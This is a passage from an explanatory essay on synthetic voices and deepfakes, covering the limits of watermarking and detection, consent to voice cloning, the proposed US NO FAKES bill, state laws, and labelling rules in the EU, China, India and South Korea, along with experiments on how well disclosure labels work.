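Suppose half of the clips sent to a fact-checker are fake. If *a* is 80%, *b* is 90% and *c* is 50%, a clean result lowers the chance that a clip is fake only from 50% to 39%. Even if all three shares were 95%, one in eight clips with a clean result would be fake. These figures are invented, but they show how small gaps in each share combine into a larger one.

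The first share is probably lowest among the fakes that matter most, because an impersonator can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. If only 20% of impersonators used a tool that does, and the other two shares stayed at 90% and 50%, a clean result would lower the chance of a fake from 50% to 48%. Good voice-cloning models are free to download, and a legal duty to mark synthetic speech is hard to enforce against someone who runs one at home. Commercial services have also been late to add watermarks. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, nothing the company generated before June 2026 has a watermark, including the imitation of President Biden in the New Hampshire robocalls. Marking began with free users and a few paid features, and the company planned to extend it to all customers during July.

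In the survival tests, the second share was below 100% even when nobody was trying to remove the mark. The third share is low because no single tool reads every mark. Serra and colleagues describe a worst case in which every company has its own checking tool and people must try them all. The present situation is close to that. ElevenLabs announced in June 2026 that it would use SynthID, but it says its tool can't read the SynthID marks of Google, Nvidia or OpenAI, and Google doesn't list ElevenLabs among the companies its website covers.

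In August 2026 Indicator looked at thirteen providers, including the talking-avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and found that seven had no dedicated public tool for recognising their own output. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every image made by its own generator.

Even perfect marking wouldn't expose a human mimic or an old voicemail, since neither would carry a mark.

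### Why a phone call carries neither

A signed record has to be attached to a file, but an ordinary phone call is a stream of compressed sound with no data about how the sound was produced.

A watermark could travel in the sound itself, though Pindrop warns that phone lines weaken it. In its developers' tests, AudioSeal's watermark survived compression and, separately, a filter that removed both high and low frequencies, as a phone line does. It did badly with a filter that removed only low frequencies, presumably because that filter removed more of them. A phone line therefore wouldn't necessarily erase the watermark, but a call can combine filtering and compression with background noise and lost sound, and an impersonator may play the clone into the phone through a loudspeaker.

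Even if the mark arrived intact, an ordinary phone wouldn't check for it. The listener would have to record the call and upload the recording, and could phone the real person in that time instead. Google also forbids automated bulk checks on its website, so a phone company couldn't use it to screen calls. The recipient of a saved voice message, however, already has a file and can check it before replying.

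### What a mark can still prove

Even so, defenders of marking can argue that finding a mark is far more informative than finding none. False alarms could still overwhelm a platform that checked every clip, as they could with a detector. But when someone already has good reason to doubt a clip, a positive result from a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate is very strong evidence that a marking tool produced the clip.

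A watermark in a caller's speech isn't proof of impersonation. Google's live translation tool marks the speech it generates, so a genuine caller who uses it will have a mark in their audio. Sarah Ezekiel's voice could also carry a mark for an innocent reason. Someone could also add a mark to a real recording to discredit it. Fletcher says nobody can copy ElevenLabs' mark onto other audio, but AudioSeal's software is public, so its mark is weaker evidence of who made a clip.

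Serra and colleagues recommend combining watermarks, signed records and detectors because none is sufficient alone. The combination can backfire if developers train detectors on watermarked fakes and unwatermarked human speech. Müller and Debus (2026) found that a detector trained this way learned to treat the watermark as the sign of a fake, so it flagged real voices as fake when they carried the watermark and missed fakes that lacked it.

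Records of origin can also help show that a recording is genuine. Serra and colleagues suggest that a parliament could store acoustic fingerprints, compact summaries of the sound, for all its official recordings. If a disputed clip matched one, it would be known to come from the archive. Failure to find a match would prove much less, because the archive might be incomplete.

Watermarks may be most useful after a fraud, when investigators want to know which tool produced a voice. Fletcher says ElevenLabs can already trace clips to the user who generated them, and the watermark lets outsiders confirm that a clip came from the company. In the New Hampshire case, investigators had e-mails and payment records. Without those, a watermark could have identified the company to ask.

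The reliability of such tracing depends on how much information survives editing. After a range of edits, San Roman and colleagues' system traced 56% of clips to the correct model version out of 10,000. When it found a mark, it identified the wrong version about 12% of the time. A match can therefore provide a lead, but it isn't reliable enough to support an accusation. San Roman and colleagues also warn that governments could use watermarks to find dissidents, and companies could use them to find whistle-blowers, some of whom may use a synthetic voice to stay anonymous.

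## Consent to being copied

A watermark can show that a company's software produced a voice, but not whether the voice's owner consented. Paul Skye Lehrman, an American voice actor, sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr in 2020 for $1,200. According to the lawsuit he later brought with another actor, Linnea Sage, the buyer said his recordings were for academic research only. In 2023 he heard what sounded like his voice on a podcast. The actors allege that the voice came from Lovo, and that the company was selling clones of both their voices under invented names. On this account, Lehrman had agreed to make recordings but not to have his voice cloned.

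### What makes consent valid

Valid consent to a replica is informed, specific and revocable, and comes from someone with the capacity to give it. To be informed, the person has to know that software will produce words they never said, and who will choose those words. Specific consent names a purpose and an end date. The end date matters more than it would for an ordinary job, because a clone can be used indefinitely and its owner can keep finding new uses for it.

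The hardest condition to meet is that people can withdraw their consent. Without it, consenting to a voice clone comes close to selling the voice. A narrator can tell a publisher to stop using a clone, but nobody can recall the audiobooks already sold, and a publisher halfway through a series would lose money if the narrator could withdraw overnight. A reasonable compromise is to let the person stop the clone from being used for any new speech while finished work stays in circulation.

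Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, which is different from the ability to speak. The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his speech after a stroke in 2013, but in 2024 he approved and released a song in a synthetic copy of his old voice. Hollabaugh (2026) reports in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* that he and his wife, Mary, later appeared in Washington to support a federal bill on replicas.

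### The listener's consent to the call

American robocall law requires consent from the person called, but not from the person whose voice is copied. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calls to mobile phones in an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. Sales calls need that agreement in writing, and emergency calls are exempt. In February 2024, soon after calls imitating President Biden reached New Hampshire voters, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

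The speaker's consent to being copied and the recipient's consent to being called can't replace each other. If Biden had licensed his voice for that message, the caller would still have needed consent from the voters it rang on their mobile phones. And a customer who agrees to automated calls from a bank can't give the bank permission to copy a newsreader's voice.

The rule suits messages generated in bulk better than calls in which a fraudster speaks live through voice conversion software, since a person is still saying the words. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act in private lawsuits, so a defendant can again dispute whether a clone is "artificial".

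### How products check permission

A cloning service can't easily tell whether someone understood what they agreed to, so it checks something simpler. The weakest check is a box that users tick to say they have permission. An impersonator will tick it anyway, so the box mainly lets the company show afterwards that the user falsely claimed to have permission.

In Consumer Reports' 2025 test, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo (which Lehrman and Sage sued) relied on a checkbox for consent. Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent, and Resemble AI asked for speech recorded live.

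A spoken statement is harder to fake than a ticked box because the service can compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the reference sample. Microsoft has speakers record a sentence acknowledging that a named company will make a synthetic version of their voice. An impersonator would need to get the real person to say that sentence, or have a clone good enough to pass the comparison.

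For a live match, the service chooses the sentence at the last moment and gives the user a short time to read it aloud. This prevents the use of an old recording, but not necessarily of a clone made with another program. Clones made with free programs often passed the verification system that Hong and colleagues tested, so a clone reading the sentence might also pass a service's check. Few impersonators would try this, though, because they could use the free program's clone for the impersonation itself.

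Changes since the 2025 test have been partial. ElevenLabs, like the makers of *Alania-2*, requires the live reading only for its higher-grade clones. That makes commercial sense, but fraudsters often need only an instant clone.

Even a perfect live match would show only that the right person spoke, not that they knew what the voice copy was for, could stop its use later or had the capacity to consent. A person with dementia might read a sentence aloud just because somebody asked. A service could let people like Sarah Ezekiel, who can't read a sentence aloud, prove their identity to a member of staff instead, though that would cost more than a tick-box.

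### Recordings that resist cloning

People can also try to protect recordings before posting them, so that nobody has to rely on a company's checks. Protective software looks for a faint sound *δ* that, when added to a recording *x*, changes the speaker vector as much as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\; s\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \quad \text{while } \delta \text{ stays quiet}$$

Here *f* is the network that computes the vector and *s* is the similarity score that voice verification uses. Listeners should still hear the same person, but a cloning system that relies on the vector should produce somebody else's voice. In 2023, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis published AntiFake, which works broadly like this, and reported a protection rate above 95% against five cloning systems.

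That rate is less reassuring when an impersonator has many recordings to choose from. If each of ten clips resists cloning 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that at least one yields a usable clone is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Failures probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but one unprotected video on a friend's page would raise it to nearly 100%.

The protection also weakens over time, because the speaker has to choose the noise when posting the recording, while an impersonator can wait for a new cloning model or better noise-removal software. *De-AntiFake* (2025) found that audio-cleaning software undid much of the protection that existing methods offered. SPEC, the method in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, protects a voice largely by spoiling the recording. For now, altering a recording may inconvenience a casual copier, but it can't replace consent.

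### What the NO FAKES bill would do

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a federal right to control replicas of themselves. It is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Donaldson (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026.

On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that his free-speech concerns included the AI-generated clips that President Trump shares and satire from The Onion. The bill's sponsor, Chris Coons, replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz offered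 to work with Blackburn, but his objection blocked that attempt, and the right remained a proposal.

The U.S. Senate committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) defines a replica as a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or likeness. It would protect everyone, living or dead, famous or not. Publishing a replica without authority would be unlawful if the publisher knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out.

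Besides the exceptions for satire and documentary, the bill exempts fleeting uses, some activity by libraries and non-profit schools, and news and sports coverage in which the replica is relevant. These content exceptions don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. Labelling a replica as AI-generated is no defence for using it without permission.

The person copied could sue for actual losses plus the publisher's profits, or for a fixed sum if that is larger: $5,000 per work if the publisher is an individual and $25,000 if it is a company. A platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the removal rules would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. Courts could also order the publisher to stop and award punitive damages for wilful violations.

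A platform would generally avoid liability by removing a replica promptly once the person complained. Sites built on users' uploads would also have to use a "digital fingerprint" of the file to find and remove later uploads of it. This would have been only limited help to Karen Herbst, the doctor whose likeness appeared in the cream advertisement, because new versions kept appearing and even a small edit might change the fingerprint.

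Blackburn presents the bill as a tool against online scams. It would do little about calls like Deborah Del Mastro's. The bill covers replicas that someone communicates or makes available to the public, which probably excludes a private call. Even if a daughter could sue, she would first have to find the caller.

The bill would require consent to be specific but does little to let people withdraw it. An adult's licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and last no more than ten years. A child's licence would need a court's approval and could last no more than five years. Nothing in the text lets an adult withdraw before the licence ends. Even after it ends, whoever holds a replica made under the licence could keep using the replica on the same terms. A union agreement that addresses replicas could set different rules.

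### American rules already in force

States have moved faster than Congress. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes it as a model for the federal bill. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, covers contracts that let an employer replace a performer with a replica. California's older law on online impersonation (SB 1411) and the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 impersonation rule target deception instead.

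| Rule | Who it protects | What it forbids | Limits and exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Everyone, and their heirs for at least ten years after death | Knowingly publishing an unauthorised copy of a voice or likeness, or supplying a tool made mainly for that | News, criticism, satire and parody, as far as the constitution protects them | Court order, damages and profits; also a misdemeanour |
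| AB 2602 (California) | People who work under a contract for their services | Relying on a vague term to replace someone's work with a replica | The term stands if it is reasonably specific, or if a lawyer or union negotiated it properly | A court won't enforce the term |
| SB 1411 (California) | Any actual person | Credible online impersonation intended to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | No offence without that intent | Up to $1,000 and a year in jail; the victim can also sue |
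| Impersonation rule (federal) | Businesses, government bodies and the people who deal with them | Falsely posing as a business, an agency or one of their officers | Doesn't cover posing as a private individual | Civil penalties and refunds, which only the commission can seek |

The federal rule would cover someone who impersonates a company's chief financial officer, as in the Arup fraud, but not someone who impersonates a victim's daughter. In February 2024, the commission proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals. Posing as a daughter to get money is still ordinary fraud without that extension, but the commission mainly has one fewer tool against it.

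Enforcement is often based on something other than the copied voice. The FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million over the New Hampshire robocalls because he displayed a false caller ID number in order to cause harm, so the fine would also have been lawful if a human mimic had recorded the message.

The federal bill would leave these state laws largely intact. It would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve laws that existed on 2 January 2025 and later ones on elections or sexually explicit replicas. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complains that the bill isn't the uniform national standard its sponsors promised. The complaint is fair, since a company would have to follow both Tennessee's rules and the federal ones.

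### Denmark, the European Union and China

In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding a likeness right to the country's copyright law, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. The terms described here are those of the proposal, which may not be in force. Anyone, not only performers, could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face or voice that others publish without consent, and could seek compensation. The protection would last for 50 years after death. Parody, satire and social criticism would generally remain lawful. The proposal resembles the American bill but works through copyright law.

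The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, treats a recording of an identifiable person's voice as personal data. It protects only living people. A company needs a legal ground to use the recording, and consent is one of six. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. These requirements come closer to the full definition of valid consent than those in the American bill.

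But a company may rely on a legal ground other than consent, such as a contract or its own legitimate interests, which gives the person less control. The regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity and lets member states make exceptions for journalism and art. People can demand erasure and sue for compensation. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These measures do little against a stranger running a free model on a home computer, because regulators cannot identify that person.

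Since January 2023, China has had a rule specifically for edited faces and voices. Services that offer such editing must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice they are editing and to obtain that person's separate consent. "Separate" means that a general agreement to a company's terms isn't enough. The rule only requires the service to prompt the user, which a tick-box could do.

China's Civil Code gives the person copied more direct help. It protects everyone's portrait against unauthorised use and digital forgery, and extends similar protection to the voice. It allows exceptions for private study, teaching, necessary news reporting and the public interest. A court can order an apology as well as damages. If a portrait licence has no clear end date, either side can end it on reasonable notice. A person who signed for a fixed period can leave early for a good reason but may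 owe compensation, which is a sensible way to handle withdrawal partway through a project such as an audiobook series.

### Should a voice be property?

The American bill calls its new right a property right. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A realistic replica can put words in people's mouths or take away their paid work.
2. People should therefore be able to decide who publishes such replicas of them.
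3. Existing law doesn't give most people that control.
4. A property right would do so at an acceptable cost to other people's speech.
5. So Congress should create one.

Few people dispute that unauthorised replicas cause harm. At a hearing on an earlier version of the NO FAKES Act, Senator Marsha Blackburn called them a threat to artists' livelihoods, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. In Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Coons extends the concern to "an 8th grader in Wilmington". Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill, accepts that replicas cause real privacy harms.

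The second premise needs a qualification because people should be able to mock a president without his permission, and the bill's exceptions allow for this. The third premise is true in most of the country, though less so in Tennessee. Copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice in it, and fraud law applies only when there is fraud.

The real disagreement is over the fourth premise. Treating the right as property lets people license it and leave it to their heirs. It also affects platforms' liability. A law known as Section 230 shields websites from most liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The bill classifies the right as intellectual property, so people could sue a platform that ignored their complaints.

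Writing for the EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the privacy harms. The EFF had objected to the 2025 version because it would push platforms towards automatic filters and help complainants unmask anonymous speakers.

The 2026 text supports part of this. A complainant can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes a platform identify a user. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, and no judge has to consider first whether the complaint is sound. The worry about filters has less support, because the bill requires a match with one specific file and otherwise disclaims any duty to monitor. A platform might still filter more broadly to be safe.

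Supporters reply that the bill has exceptions for speech and a way to contest removals. A knowingly false complaint would cost the sender at least $25,000. According to Roll Call, Coons calls the bill a "real compromise", and TikTok and YouTube support it. Their support has some value because they would have to run the system, but companies of that size can afford lawyers and filters that a small forum can't.

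The process for contesting a removal is poor. The complainant only has to sign electronically and state a good-faith belief, but the person who posted the clip must sign a statement by hand in front of a notary and accept that the complainant may sue. The platform can then choose to restore the clip, but must wait at least 14 days, so a satirist whose clip was removed ten days before an election could not get it restored in time.

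Under the bill, a platform that reasonably believed a clip wasn't a replica would owe only actual losses. But this limit doesn't expressly cover a platform that recognised a replica and reasonably mistook it for lawful satire, which is the case that worries Cruz. NetChoice therefore seems right to predict that platforms would remove too much, at least for clips that are hard to classify.

The EFF's case is stronger against the bill's procedures than against giving people a right over replicas. Congress could require a judge's approval before a platform unmasks a speaker, and make contesting a removal as easy as demanding one. It could also drop the parts that protect businesses more than the person copied, such as the clause that lets a record company sue over replicas of its exclusive artists. The revised bill would keep the first three premises and look more like a right of privacy.

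### Four hard cases

Sound-alike actors raise the question of whether a voice can belong to one person. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial in which a former backing singer imitated her. The NO FAKES bill wouldn't cover that commercial, because the voice wasn't computer-generated. A sound-alike could also license a clone of her own natural voice, which listeners might then mistake for a star's. OpenAI faced a complaint of this kind in 2024, when Scarlett Johansson said that one of its voices sounded like hers. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress, and it paused the voice.

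Under the bill, a sound-alike may license her own voice, and a star may forbid replicas readily identifiable as the star's. Pure coincidence is a defence only if the complainant isn't publicly known or has a voice without commercial value. A famous complainant could therefore win even if the likeness was accidental, as long as the publisher knew the replica was unauthorised. This goes too far, because an actor shouldn't lose the use of her own voice when someone more famous has a similar one, unless the seller exploits the confusion.

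Lehrman and Sage's dispute is about how much an old agreement permits. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their claims for breach of contract, misuse of their voices and deceptive business practices go ahead, but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the buyers told them. It suggests, though, that a state law written long before voice cloning can protect a voice against it. A Beijing court reached a similar result in 2024, awarding a voice actor 250,000 yuan after a company used her audiobook recordings to build a synthetic voice. The court held that permission to own and exploit the recordings didn't include permission to clone her voice.

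The federal bill's licence rules would apply only to agreements signed after it becomes law, so a studio could still rely on an actor's old contract for "all media now known or later invented". California's AB 2602 goes further because it can block a vague term in an older contract when a replica is used for a new performance.

Nobody can ask a dead relative for permission to copy them. The bill passes the right to heirs for ten years. They can renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they have kept the voice or likeness in public use. This gives the family control, but an heir's permission isn't the dead person's consent, and an heir could license a replica that the person would have hated. The renewal rule also gives families a reason to keep using the voice or likeness publicly. A grandson who plays a clone of his grandmother privately would probably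 need nobody's permission under the bill.

The bill mainly addresses deception and commercial use, so it deals poorly with insults to the dead. It might not even help the parents of the murdered children whose voices a social media channel synthesised. The bill exempts replicas that depict people biographically, even with some fiction, unless they give the false impression of being authentic recordings. Few viewers would have thought those recordings were authentic, so the channel could argue that the exemption applies.

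A person may agree to a replica while well and later develop dementia. Losing capacity doesn't cancel an earlier valid consent, just as it doesn't cancel a will. But the person can no longer decide whether to allow a new use, and may not be able to withdraw consent. The original consent should therefore cover only the uses it named, and ideally the person will also have named someone who can end those uses.

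As introduced in May, the U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) let an "authorized representative" sign a licence for a living adult. The text that U.S. Congress printed after the committee vote requires the adult's own signature, although representatives can still sign for children and for the dead. This appears to stop a guardian from selling the voice of someone with dementia. It would also stop a guardian from renewing a licence that the person had valued, and it gives nobody a clear power to end one early. If a retired broadcaster licensed a voice clone for ten years and lost capacity in the second, the company could keep using it on the agreed terms for the other eight, even if hearing it distressed the broadcaster.

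## Labels that disclose synthetic speech and video

The retired broadcaster's licence determines whether the company may use the cloned voice, but someone who hears the clone on the radio learns nothing from the licence. Disclosure means telling the audience that a voice or face is synthetic, and it is separate from consent. A fan who posts a clone of a singer captioned "made with AI" has disclosed the copy but had no permission to make it. A podcast company might also clone its presenters' voices with their permission, under contract, and not tell listeners.

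Lawmakers mostly keep labelling and consent separate, as the NO FAKES bill does. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accept that labelling doesn't release them from any duty to get the depicted person's consent. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate material of identifiable people who haven't agreed to it, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing it. The ban applies even if the material is labelled.

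### Labels for people and marks for machines

A label is something a person can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of a video or a spoken sentence before a clip. Only software can read a watermark or a signed record of origin. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of disclosure. The "provider", usually the company that makes the tool, must ensure that software can recognise the tool's output as synthetic. The "deployer", who uses the tool professionally, must disclose any deep fake to the audience.

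Suppose an advertising agency uses a cloning service to make a radio advertisement in a celebrity's voice. The service has to mark the audio, and the agency has to tell listeners that the voice is synthetic. The agency can't rely on the service's hidden mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to perceive the disclosure without a special tool.

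### Who must label under the AI Act

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated sound, images or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented doctor counts as well as a copy of a real one. Content can be a deep fake even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone. If the audience is likely to include children or older people, it may be enough that the content would mislead them.

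A replica can need a label even if the person it copies has authorised it. The guidelines give the example of a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff. A cloned voice for a fictional character in an audiobook doesn't need a label, as long as nobody is misled about who is narrating.

The duty to label has large gaps:

- People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, even if they post a deep fake on social media.
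- A platform or broadcaster that only passes on somebody else's deep fake isn't a deployer, though other laws may require it to act.
- The duty doesn't apply where the law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

Art and satire are subject to a lighter disclosure rule. The makers of a film with a digitally de-aged actor must still disclose the alteration, but in a way that doesn't spoil the film. The lighter rule covers only work that is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. If the work also informs, as a documentary does, the ordinary rule applies. This seems a fair compromise, though satirists can't be sure how obvious their satire must be to qualify.

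Toolmakers are also exempt from marking output if their tools only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. The marking duty covers open-source systems, but not a freely released model that isn't a complete system in itself. So someone who publishes only a voice-cloning model may not have to mark its output, while a company that builds an app around the same model has to.

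Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems by a year or more but barely delayed the duties on synthetic media. It gave providers of tools already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that extension has ended. Deep fakes made before August don't need labels.

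The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so a business with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €30,000.

The code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. Toolmakers that sign it generally promise to mark content with both a signed record and a watermark. Deployers promise to open a synthetic recording with a short spoken notice in plain language, and to repeat the notice or play a reminder tone during long or live audio where appropriate. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that their own methods of complying are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

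### China, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, distinguish "explicit" labels, which people can perceive, from "implicit" labels in a file's data. Toolmakers must add implicit labels to all synthetic files and explicit labels to types of content that could mislead the public, including cloned voices and swapped faces. Platforms must check uploads and label them as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated, depending on the evidence. Ordinary people must also declare synthetic content they post, a requirement that Europe does not impose on personal use.

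A user in China can still ask the maker of a synthesis tool for a file without an explicit label. The maker may supply it after telling the user that they are now responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. This record could help trace an impersonator, but the person who received the call would have heard no label.

The Indian government announced its rules on 10 February 2026. They bind online services that offer tools for making or spreading synthetic media, according to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* explains that lawful synthetic video needs a prominent visible label and that audio needs a notice before it starts. Services must also embed permanent data about the file's origin where technically feasible. The rules took effect ten days after the announcement, according to Hogan Lovells' *India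 introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Platforms must remove illegal content within three hours of an official order.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that supply AI products or services to tell users clearly when sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality come from AI. As in Europe, art may carry a less intrusive notice. People who only use the tools have no duty to label, so an advertiser who removes a label might not be breaking this law.

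| | Who has the duty | Form for audio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Toolmakers mark, professional users disclose | Clear notice by first exposure; under the code, spoken at the start | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China | Toolmakers, platforms and people who post | Spoken notice or set rhythm at the start, the end or a suitable point between | Depends on other laws |
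| India | Online services | Notice before the clip | A platform may lose its legal protection for users' posts |
| South Korea | Businesses that supply AI | Clear notice, with no wording fixed by the Act | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

South Korea can fine a business for an unlabelled deepfake only after the business ignores an order to correct the fault, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

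The Chinese rule on timing is weak because it allows a notice at the end of a clip, after the listener has believed it. The permitted rhythm is short-long, short-short, Morse code for "AI". Few listeners will recognise it unless somebody has told them what it means.

### What experiments have found

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether trust cues affect how well people detect synthetic speech. They played 20 clips to each of 47 Americans, who marked any parts that sounded fake. Five clips were genuine, five were synthetic and ten mixed the two. The researchers varied whether participants read that they were evaluating a helpful new technology or guarding against an attacker, whether they saw pleasant or unpleasant pictures, and whether a clip had a label about its origin. None of these three cues had a significant main effect on detection.

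The label in this study read "This originates from a verified source", which is nearly the opposite of an AI label. It appeared at random on about half the clips, whether they were genuine or not. The experiment therefore tested whether false reassurance makes people less alert, and that result doesn't show that AI labels fail.

A reassuring label may slightly reduce how much synthetic speech listeners detect. Listeners marked 3.1 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when there was no label, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point less to 7 points more. A 7-point difference would be large, since they marked only 19% of the synthetic speech overall. They also spent about half a minute less on clips with the label. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, which probably made them less likely to trust the label than they would be at home.

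*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of label the new laws require by showing ten designs to 911 people in a simulated social media feed. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited a post, but didn't significantly change whether they liked it, commented on it or shared it.

A deepfake can influence people even when they believe a label identifying it as fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Viewers warned that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including viewers who said they believed the warning. Some may have thought the experiment required them to use the video. The result is still worrying, because a fake confession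 is no evidence of guilt.

A similar result for written arguments is less troubling. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the labelled messages were about as persuasive as the others. That can be reasonable, since an argument may be sound whoever wrote it. A plea for money in a daughter's voice is different, because it gives a parent reason to send money only if the daughter made it.

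Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* that general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos, without making them better at spotting fakes. An accurate label on a particular clip should do less of this harm.

### Does a label let people discount what they hear?

The case for labels assumes that people who know a voice is synthetic will give its words less weight. For that to work, five things have to happen:

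1. The label is present when the person hears the voice.
2. The person notices it.
3. The person understands what it means.
4. The person remembers it when making a decision.
5. The person acts on it.

If each step succeeded 80% of the time when the earlier ones had, the label would work for only about one person in three.

Indicator's audits of AI-generated posts showed that platforms often fail at the first step. The second step depends on where the label is. Under the European code, people should be able to recognise labels at once, without clicking on anything, and video labels should reappear after advertising breaks, since many viewers miss the beginning.

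It is harder to ensure that viewers understand a label. "AI" on a video might mean that software invented the whole speech or altered one face. The code encourages deployers to add "generated" or "modified" but doesn't require it. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that labels with clear text did better than icons alone in user tests. Even a well-understood label reveals only where the content came from, so viewers can't judge whether content is true by the presence or absence of a label.

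The fourth step is especially difficult with speech, because a spoken notice is gone once the listener has heard it. Reminders help, but a notice heard only once or twice is harder for someone with a poor memory to remember. The experiments on confessions and policy messages suggest that the last step can fail even when the others succeed.

Nearly all of this is harder on a live call. There may be no picture to put an icon on, and the listener can't replay the opening. In Deborah Del Mastro's case, a notice at the start of the call might have come before any synthetic speech, and she would have had to remember it for hours while fearing for her daughter's life.

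Article 50 has a separate rule for automated callers. The maker of an AI system that talks directly with people must design it so that they learn, by the start of the conversation, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission adds that an AI agent should reveal on whose behalf it is acting. This should help people who receive calls from a bank's automated assistant. The rule probably doesn't apply when a person speaks through voice conversion software, because the listener is dealing with a human.

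A criminal skips the first step, and the other four no longer matter. The duty to label may still apply, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so a career fraudster who clones voices in Europe would seem to be a deployer. But making it a second offence to leave out the label is unlikely to deter someone already prepared to commit fraud.

Labels on honest content could help fraudsters if people come to assume that anything without a label is real. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a small effect of this kind. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect for telephone calls, where few people expect a label, but the risk is a good reason not to advertise labels as a way to recognise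 fraud.

### What labels can still do

Defenders of labelling can argue that it has purposes besides stopping criminals. Advertisers, broadcasters, employers and political campaigns also use synthetic voices. A customer who hears a celebrity recommend a pension would want to know that the celebrity never spoke the words, even if the advertisement is lawful and the celebrity was paid. These users are likely to apply the labels, because most of them can be identified, have something to lose and are within reach of the law.

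A missing label can also be easier to prove than an intention to deceive. The FCC's fine over the New Hampshire robocalls depended on a false caller number. If a political consultant made similar calls in the European Union today, omitting the disclosure would itself be an offence, even if the consultant displayed a real number and thought the message was harmless. Anyone with grounds to think a deployer has broken the rule can complain to the authorities.

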